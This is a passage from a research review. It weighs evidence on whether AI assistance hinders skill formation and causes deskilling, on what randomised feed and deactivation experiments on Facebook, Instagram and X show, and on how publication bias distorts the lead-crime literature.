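*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test on adults, run by two researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers through an online platform for paid work and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, this half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about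 a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower, the same figure as in the Turkish trial. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster.

The effect was 0.74 SD, much larger than the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness. But each group had only 26 people, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

Four programmers who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the stronger ones may have preferred to write their own code, so the gap doesn't show that people can avoid the harm by asking better questions.

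In the first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to a platform where they could watch screen recordings. Any online study of unaided skill that doesn't supervise participants may partly measure how good the AI is.

### Essays and brain recordings

The study that attracted the most attention is also the weakest of the four main ones. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues report that 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't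 quote from their own essay, compared with 11% in the other groups.

Neither result shows lasting harm. People's brains may well do less when a task is easier, and people can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write. Only the fourth session tested former ChatGPT users without the tool. Their brain connectivity was lower in some frequency bands, but only 18 people took part in that session, some switching to ChatGPT and others away from it. Even if they were split evenly, with nine in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

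In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They also object that it ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how it corrected for running so many. Without correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives at the usual 5% level. The study's paper also reports opposite results for quoting in the fourth session in two places. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used nothing, which doesn't fit the idea that "cognitive debt" grows with the amount of help. The study justifies running a larger one, but it is very weak evidence that ChatGPT harms people's ability to think.

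### When AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite of the Turkish trial. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for this task scored 0.28 SD higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later than those who were not.

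One possible reason is that both groups spent the same amount of time learning, though students with AI spent slightly less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Walker and colleagues summarise a Brazilian trial in which students chose how long to work on a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those without, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. AI can make studying more efficient and still reduce how much people learn if they study for less time. If the students with ChatGPT had learned 20% more per hour, they would still have learned a third less overall.

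Contractor and Reyes also report that the gains faded among students who had AI write for them. This agrees with the programmers' results, but only about seven students (9% of the AI users) were in that group.

Walker and colleagues reviewed a database of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found that only 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. In the latest round, 201 of 868 new papers were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, but only 32 of those met the review's standard. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains.

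It does include several trials that lasted two months or more.

| Participants | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 American university students | One semester | AI tutor for mathematical proofs, or no AI feedback | Better homework, no significant difference in unaided exams |
| 770 Taiwanese high-school students | Five months | AI tutor with an adaptive or a fixed order of exercises | 0.15 SD higher in an unaided exam with the adaptive order |
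| 28,833 students on a Turkish online course | One semester | Personalised AI messages, or standard materials | Slightly higher midterm scores, no significant difference in the final exam |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | AI in half of maths lessons, or normal lessons | 0.26 SD higher in maths |
| 2,816 Turkish pupils | One semester | Teachers with or without an AI chatbot | No change in average exam scores, lower motivation and confidence |

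None of these trials gave some students an ordinary chatbot for a whole term's homework and kept it from the rest, although that is the use that worries people most. The American trial came closest, and there AI again improved the homework but not the exam results.

The last trial is a rare randomised test of ambient exposure. Only the teachers had the chatbot, and nobody told the pupils about it. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been performing below the median. A survey of the pupils' own AI use would have missed the drop.

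### Doctors who look for polyps

Besides keeping students from learning a skill, AI use could cause experts to lose one. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń's team of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

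This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or a seasonal pattern could explain some or all of the fall. A group of doctors who never got AI would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, and this study also had no group that never used AI. The Norwegian doctors knew that AI was gone, whereas it had become part of routine practice in the Polish centres. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may search less carefully without it.

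### Skills not learned, lost or no longer needed

A low score without AI could mean that someone never learned the skill, lost it, or no longer needs it. Testing people before they start using AI distinguishes the first two. The Turkish pupils and the programmers were learning something new, so their results can only show a failure to learn. The Polish endoscopists were already experts, so if the fall in their performance was real, they had lost some ability or stopped applying it.

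Researchers without an earlier test could give people a few hours of practice and see how quickly they improve, because people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than beginners learn it. They could also compare people who trained with AI and people who trained without it, much as Nevin compared birth cohorts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists this way and found that those who had trained with AI later did better independent work, but the sample was far too small to settle the matter.

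Whether a skill is still needed depends on how well people do in real conditions, including when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate in colonoscopies from 30% to 35%, but the doctor's rate without it falls to 25%. Detection still improves on average if AI is available for more than half of the colonoscopies. If AI doesn't raise the rate, no benefit offsets the lost skill.

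Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may redirect their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation". The hypothesis is reasonable, but a study would need to show that those other tasks improved to support it. In a reply published alongside, Budzyń's team say that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

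For programmers, losing some skills may matter less than losing others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because an AI query can easily fix syntax errors. The biggest gap between people who had learned with AI and those who had not was in debugging, which people need to check the AI's work. A direct test would give programmers an AI assistant and code with a bug that the assistant misses. If those who had learned with AI found the bug as often as the others, their weaker unaided skills would matter much less.

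### Exam results as a measure of the whole population

Schools and colleges already test millions of people every year without AI. If 10,000 comparable pupils sit the same supervised test each year, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of only 0.04 standard deviations in the average score between two years. They can also use results from before ChatGPT existed, which a new trial can't provide. Coursework and unsupervised tests are much less useful, because students can complete them with AI.

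*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. There was no such fall in supervised placement tests, which is strong evidence that students were using AI when unsupervised.

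The evidence on learning is more limited because it comes from 6,698 answers in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, that would be a drop to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

Two separate causes could have produced these opposite changes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could easily explain them. Students who sat the test in 2020 had learned most of their school maths before the pandemic, whereas a typical 18-year-old in 2025 was about 13 when schools closed. If lost schooling damaged word-problem skills more than graph-reading, supervised scores would have fallen even without ChatGPT, while cheating raised the unsupervised ones. The data on correct answers begin in 2020, so they can't show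 what was happening before the pandemic.

Comparing two types of problem also misses any harm that affects both, such as less patience with maths in general. The comparison will get worse because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser.

National averages are even easier to misread. A new version of an exam may be harder, pupils may do worse on a screen than on paper, or different pupils may take it. Suppose only the ablest half of pupils take an optional exam, but the top 60% take it after colleges encourage more pupils to apply. The average falls by 0.15 SD even though no pupil has become less able. Researchers can reduce these problems by reusing some of the same questions every year and adjusting for who took the test.

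The pandemic will gradually become less of a problem. Children who are ten in 2026 were about four when schools closed, so most of them missed little school, and researchers could compare their scores with those of ten-year-olds in 2019. But in the ALEKS data, children of about that age were the only group whose study time showed no sign of AI use.

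## Randomised experiments on social media feeds and account deactivation

Social media companies constantly show different users different versions of a feed to see which keeps people on the site. In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics use its testing systems to study politics and well-being. Those trials had far more participants than any of the chatbot trials. Other researchers have since found ways to run feed experiments without a company's permission.

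### Changed feeds around the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the US presidential election. For three months, the researchers replaced Meta's ranking algorithms with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, attitudes and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party) did not change significantly.

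A companion experiment with 23,000 Facebook users removed reshared posts for three months and also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Olivier Bergeron-Boutin's team published another experiment in July 2026. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), for half of its nearly 16,000 users, the team removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform.

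However, the change removed only about three of the 250 posts that Facebook users viewed each day. Untrustworthy content was also concentrated among a few people. It made up about 60% of the political and social posts that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. If removing it had helped only those users, by 0.2 SD each, the average improvement across all users would have been 0.005 SD, which the trial would very probably have missed.

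### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but Meta changed that algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to show that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

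Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown only 22% less than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The measures began partway through, so if the other assumptions hold, the usual algorithm's figure would lie between 22% and 41%.

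During the experiment, one of the two randomised groups had a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. This seriously weakens the claim that the algorithm normally protects users from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the comparison between the two groups was still fair, but the experiment may have missed effects that the algorithm has in an ordinary month.

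Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have differed if they had compared the status quo algorithm with another alternative. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the status quo itself had changed, which the paper didn't report. The debate then extended to Meta's role in the research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which responds to two of the project's academics, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The project's academics say that they were unpaid, had the final say over the analysis and text, and could publish whatever they found. That is a good answer to the charge that Meta censored the results, but it doesn't address changes to the product during a study.

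### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a time. As part of the Meta project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study. Zhao and colleagues took the same precaution in their trial of AI assistants.

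After the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Staying off Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD (p < 0.001), and staying off Instagram by 0.041 SD (p = 0.016). Only the Facebook result remained significant after adjustment for the study's many other outcomes.

An effect of 0.060 SD would move the median user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. This is a little over a fifth of the average benefit of psychological treatments in a large meta-analysis. The estimate is for people who stayed off completely. Some participants logged back in, so the intention-to-treat effect was about 0.87 × 0.060 = 0.052 SD.

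Among participants who let the researchers track their phone use, leaving Facebook cut time on it by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. The trial therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. If all apps with feeds were equally harmful, switching between them would not change well-being, and this design could not detect the harm.

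The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18–24, at 0.111 SD, while the benefit of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. These comparisons are tentative because Allcott and colleagues had not planned them in advance. The sample is also unusual because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. People unwilling to leave for $25 a week could not take part, which probably excluded many of the most attached users.

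When Allcott and colleagues also applied standard correlational methods to the same data, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This is a reason for caution about the cohort studies of chatbot users.

### Re-ranking feeds from the browser

Researchers can change what people see on a platform without its cooperation by using a browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser. When someone opens X (formerly Twitter), the site sends a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts them and sends them to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them before the user sees them. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to the method, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report an average delay of three seconds when the feed first loads. They advise processing the control group's posts in the same way and discarding the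 result, so that both groups wait equally long.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran two experiments on the feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. For a week, one experiment moved flagged posts far down people's feeds, and the other, with different people, added more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees in the first experiment (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) and fell by 2.5 degrees in the second (0.2 to 4.8).

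Both estimates are only just statistically significant, so they may well be too large. But the two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds, so the researchers had much more to remove than Bergeron-Boutin's team did. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey after the experiment. Nobody tested whether the change in political feelings lasted.

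In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Some moved compassionate or curious posts up the feed, and another added news from reliable sources.

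Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmth towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

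Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no true effects, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about 40% of the time. The polarisation result is therefore less convincing on its own, although all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 qualified for the analysis, and the final survey had just 3,739 responses, but the researchers found no sign that drop-out differed between the groups.

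The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, where most people mainly use social media. Saveski told the science journalist Simon Makin that changing feeds inside apps is technically harder. If participants did a third of their scrolling on a computer and the effect was proportional to their exposure to the changed feed, changing the feed on phones too would have reduced polarisation by about 0.08 SD. The study also excluded people who use social media only on a phone, who may respond differently.

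An extension also has access only to the posts that the platform sends. If the platform has already chosen the most provocative 35 posts out of thousands, reordering them can't show what a very different selection would do.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X already let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) needed no extension to change people's feeds. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations (SD).

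| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

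Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, but switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithmic feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined attitudes should have moved by about −0.12 SD. The reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules that out. The difference between the two experiments is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

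Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry largely to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People assigned to switch to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even on a chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. In the other experiment, people who left the algorithm did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed, so they still saw posts from the accounts they had already chosen.

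This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. They inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the trial. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in personality. Someone who avoids an algorithm because they dislike being manipulated might react more strongly to it.

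### Why removing an exposure may not reveal its harm

A change in political opinion isn't necessarily a harm, but harms can persist in the same way. Stopping an exposure undoes only the part of a harm that doesn't persist, so the effect of stopping can be smaller than the effect of starting. On X, the effect of starting was 0.12 SD, and almost none of it seems to have been the kind that disappears within seven weeks.

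Most participants in the Meta experiments had probably used ranked feeds for years, and a chronological feed still showed them accounts that the algorithm may have led them to follow. A quotation in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* makes a similar point, that the null results don't mean social media never created polarisation in the past. The experiments are good evidence that three months on a different feed does little to change adults' politics, but much weaker evidence about what the original feed had already done.

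Deactivating an account is a more complete test than changing the feed's algorithm because it also removes posts from followed accounts. But, like a break from chatbots, it can reveal only harm that stopping use reverses. If a removal trial finds no effect, regulators shouldn't expect removal to help current users much in the short term, but removal could still prevent harm to people who haven't started using the product.

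Researchers could measure the whole effect of a product by randomising people who are about to start using it. This is now difficult for social media because so few adults have never used it. Even the people using the chronological feed in the X trial may have used X's algorithmic feed before.

### When both groups live with the same feed

Interference is another reason why a feed trial can miss harm. If a feed rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and someone whom researchers assign to a calmer feed will still hear the arguments at work. A simple model shows how much of the harm this can hide:

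hostility = a × own use of the feed + b × share of the population using it

Suppose using a feed raises a person's own hostility by 0.03 SD, and living in a society where almost everyone uses it raises their hostility by another 0.10 SD. A trial that compares users with non-users in the same society will find only the 0.03 SD effect, because both groups are equally exposed to the society-wide effect and it cancels out. Removing the feed from everyone would reduce hostility by 0.13 SD. Recruiting a million participants would make the 0.03 SD estimate more precise, but the trial still couldn't measure the society-wide effect unless the researchers randomised whole groups.

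Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't measure these wider effects. A few thousand people with a browser extension are too few to give politicians a reason to change their posts. The researchers expect the wider effects to be beneficial, since less polarised users share less polarising content and creators would have a reason to write differently. But the effects could also be harmful, for instance if creators learned to make divisive posts that the new ranking misclassified as constructive.

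Interference can distort a deactivation trial too. If a woman's friends all left Instagram with her, they might meet more often, so the benefit of everyone leaving could be larger than the 0.041 SD that Allcott and colleagues measured. It could also be smaller, because people who leave alone may rely on friends who are still on Instagram to pass on news. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges includes such effects, and its estimate was larger, at 0.085 SD. But it covered college students and the Facebook of 2004–2006, so we can't use the difference between the two estimates to calculate how much harm spreads between users.

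Social norms are especially difficult to study in this way. William Brady's team gave 2,000 American partisans one of three custom feeds on the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that ranking posts by engagement amplified contentious content and increased moral outrage. The team also wanted to know whether such a feed makes people overestimate how acceptable hostile posts are. A referee who reviewed the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* objected that exposure to hostility could make people more hostile themselves. People who thought hostile posts had become more acceptable would then be right, because the norm itself would have changed.

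Simulations are another way to study interference. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how the effects of a changed feed depend on the share of users who get it. With the simulated chronological feed, users engage less on average, but their engagement spreads more evenly across the accounts they already follow. Such a model can show which effects are possible, but the size of those effects depends on assumptions about how people influence one another, and trials of individual users don't measure that influence.

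### The shortage of trials with minors

The public debate about social media is mostly about teenagers, but the participants in these trials were all adults, with an average age of about 50 in the X trial. The closest evidence is Allcott and colleagues' tentative result for women aged 18–24 on Instagram. Many of these women had probably used Instagram since their early teens, so an extra five weeks off it couldn't show how those early years had affected them.

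Trials with minors are harder to run, because researchers need consent from parents as well as children, and a company may not want to be seen experimenting on children. But many children don't have an account yet. If their parents agreed to let researchers pick at random which children would wait an extra year, the trial could measure the effect of starting, including any harm that a later break wouldn't undo. It would still miss part of the effect, because the children who waited would go to school with friends who already had accounts.

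## Publication bias and how a whole literature is read

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish some results than others. If ten teams test whether chatbots make people lonelier and only the two with striking results publish, someone who reads every published study will still get the wrong answer. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, has the same problem. Researchers can't read the missing studies, but they can look for signs of them in the published ones.

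### Funnel plots and bias regression

A funnel plot shows each estimate as a dot, with the size of the effect along the bottom and its precision (one divided by the standard error) up the side. If all the studies measure the same effect and none are missing, the dots form an upside-down funnel. Imprecise studies scatter widely and evenly at the bottom, and precise ones gather around the true value at the top. If small studies with weak or negative results stay unpublished, one bottom corner is empty. Chivers (2021) describes a conspicuous gap in the plot for lead and crime.

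Imprecise studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate an effect, so bias regression tests whether estimates grow as studies get less precise:

estimate = θ + β × standard error + random error

The intercept, θ, is the predicted result of a study with a standard error of zero, which would be so precise that selection for significance could hardly distort it. The slope, β, measures the bias. Suppose four studies of chatbots and loneliness have been published.

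| Study | Standard error | Estimated rise in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 SD | 0.05 SD |
| B | 0.05 SD | 0.11 SD |
| C | 0.10 SD | 0.21 SD |
| D | 0.15 SD | 0.31 SD |

The four estimates average 0.17 SD. But they lie on the line estimate = 0.01 + 2 × standard error, so the regression estimates the effect without publication bias at only 0.01 SD. Each estimate is just over twice its standard error, a suspicious pattern that could arise if only significant results were published.

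In practice, analysts usually divide the whole equation by the standard error, which gives precise studies more weight:

t = θ × (1 ÷ standard error) + β

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The effect free of bias is now the slope, and the bias is the intercept.

The method can overcorrect. Suppose the true effect in the example is 0.05 SD and study A measured it correctly. The straight line still gives 0.01 SD, because the true relationship is curved: selection inflates small studies a lot but hardly affects large ones. A common alternative uses the squared standard error, which gives an intercept of 0.05 SD for these four studies when precise studies get more weight. It tends to work better when there is a real effect, but the analyst doesn't know in advance whether there is one.

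Small studies may also find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. A small trial might recruit lonely people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot, while a large survey includes anyone who has ever opened ChatGPT. Studies also use different statistical methods, and Higney and colleagues point out that instrumental variables usually give less precise estimates than ordinary regression. If those estimates are also larger because the method corrects for errors in measuring exposure, the funnel plot will be lopsided even if every study was published.

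### Twenty-four studies of lead and crime

Higney and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of lead and crime. They found 31 papers with relevant estimates and could convert the estimates from 24 of those papers to a common scale, which gave them 542 estimates. They had to leave out the Cincinnati study of arrests because it reported ratios of arrest rates without the baseline rate needed for the conversion.

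The common scale was the partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely lead and crime vary together after adjustment for other factors. The January 2022 draft reports these averages, adjusted for publication bias and for differences between the studies.

| Estimates included | Mean partial correlation |
|---|---|
| All 24 studies | 0.16 |
| Correlational estimates | 0.29 |
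| Comparisons of places | 0.25 |
| Comparisons of individuals | 0.03 |
| Quasi-experimental estimates, from seven studies | 0.01 |

The quasi-experimental group, which includes the natural experiments on petrol, pipes, roads, blood-test cut-offs and moss, has an average of 0.01. A partial correlation is a poor guide to how much harm an exposure does, so this average doesn't show that lead's effect on crime disappears once researchers deal with confounding, though it has encouraged that view. Confounding probably explains part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.01.

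Suppose half of all children are exposed to lead, and this raises their risk of a conviction from 2% to 3%. That is a 50% increase, yet the correlation between exposure and conviction is only 0.03, because most exposed children are never convicted and many unexposed ones are. In the Swedish moss study, the average partial correlation was 0.003, but its estimates implied that 10% less lead meant about 0.7% less crime. Comparisons of places tend to give much larger correlations than comparisons of individuals, as Robinson found with illiteracy.

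This also makes the funnel plot hard to interpret. Nevin's first paper, based on a few decades of national figures, had an average partial correlation of 0.94. The Swedish study of 800,000 children was far more precise, and its average was close to zero. These studies would make the funnel lopsided even if researchers had published every analysis of lead and crime. One of the highest averages, 0.74, comes from Lauritsen and colleagues, who concluded that the link with serious violence was probably an artefact of police records.

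Elasticities, which give the percentage change in crime for a 1% change in lead, are easier to compare. Higney and colleagues could calculate them for 11 of the studies, and the average before correction was 0.19. The basic bias regression reduced it to 0.11, with a standard error of 0.03. Six other corrections gave results from −0.06 to 0.15. So the literature probably exaggerates the effect of lead, but nobody can say precisely by how much. The same basic regression gave −0.003 when applied to the partial correlations, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

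### From an elasticity to a share of the homicide decline

The median blood lead of American children fell by 88% between 1976 and 2009. The January 2022 draft multiplies this by the elasticity to estimate how far lead reduced homicide:

0.11 × 88% = 9.7%

The actual homicide rate fell by 54% between 1989 and 2014, so lead's share of the decline is

9.7 ÷ 54 = 18%

The draft rounds these figures to 10% and 20%. The 10% in its abstract is the fall in homicide due to lead, but that figure is easy to mistake for lead's share of the decline.

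That share changed considerably between versions. Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* quotes the abstract of an earlier version with 529 estimates, and Higney reproduces the abstract of the version printed in November 2022.

| Version | Elasticity | Share of the fall in homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0–36% |
| January 2022 draft | 0.11 | About 18% |
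| August 2022 appendix, all studies | 0.03 to 0.32 | 6–52% |
| August 2022 appendix, quasi-experimental studies | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0–5% |
| Printed version | 0.09 | 7–28% |

Every version drew on 24 studies, so most of the change between versions came from how the researchers analysed them. The ranges in the appendix come from converting partial correlations into elasticities, which required guessing how much of the variation in lead and in crime other factors explain. Higney and colleagues admit that their choice was somewhat arbitrary. Their range is wide enough that lead could be the most important cause of the fall in homicide or could hardly matter.

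Simply multiplying the elasticity by the 88% fall in lead assumes that an estimate meant for small changes also applies to a large one. If each further 1% cut in lead instead lowers homicide by 0.11% of its current level, the rate ends up at 0.12^0.11 = 0.79 of where it began. That 21% fall is about 39% of the actual decline, more than double the draft's figure. We can't tell which calculation is right by correcting for publication bias.

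### Does a shortage of negative results prove bias?

The journalist Kevin Drum, who did much to popularise the lead-crime hypothesis, replied in Jabberwocking's *Has the Lead-Crime Hypothesis Been Debunked?* that a real effect would also produce few negative results. Drum counted 22 positive associations in the 24 studies. He argued that if the true partial correlation were 0.33, estimates should cluster around that value and few would fall below zero.

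The logic is sound, because with a true correlation of 0.33 and a standard error of 0.10, only about one estimate in 2,000 would be negative. But bias regression tests whether imprecise studies find larger effects than precise ones, regardless of how many results are negative. In this literature, they do. If the true correlation were 0.33 everywhere, the largest studies would also find about 0.33.

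Drum conceded in a footnote that the estimates are spread fairly smoothly from 0 to 1 and don't cluster around 0.33. He suggested this was because every study used different data. That is a better defence than his main objection, since mixing national time series with records of individual children can produce an asymmetric funnel without any publication bias. Such a mix also means there is no single "effect of lead on crime" for the average to estimate.

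In a later post on Jabberwocking, Drum accepted that some publication bias was likely but doubted that it was large, because studies of lead and crime take years and researchers would be reluctant to abandon one. His argument is plausible for whole studies, but researchers who publish every study they finish can still choose which analyses to include. The 24 papers contain an average of 23 estimates each, and Nevin tried 14 lags before choosing the best one.

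Drum also argued that the best evidence comes from studies that follow individuals, but he was too generous in saying that they show roughly the expected increase in crime. As Drum noted in an earlier post, one of them found an effect on juvenile behaviour but none on arrests, and in Dunedin the link with convictions was weak.

### Reviews of evidence on individuals

Two later reviews left out comparisons of places or gave weight to other kinds of evidence. *The association between lead exposure and crime*, by Maria Jose Talayero's team, reviewed 17 papers from 13 studies that measured lead in individuals. The outcomes included aggression and delinquency as well as crime. The team had planned to pool the results, but only two studies used the same measures of exposure and outcome, so they described the findings instead.

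Some of the associations are large. Among 89,000 children in Milwaukee, those whose blood lead peaked between 5 and 10 micrograms per decilitre were 2.5 times as likely to commit gun violence later as those who stayed below 5, and the ratio was 3.5 for those who reached 20 or more. Other results are inconsistent. In a Chicago study of 212 people, those with higher lead levels showed more antisocial behaviour but were not arrested more often. A South African study tested six kinds of violent behaviour and found a significant association with only one, physical violence.

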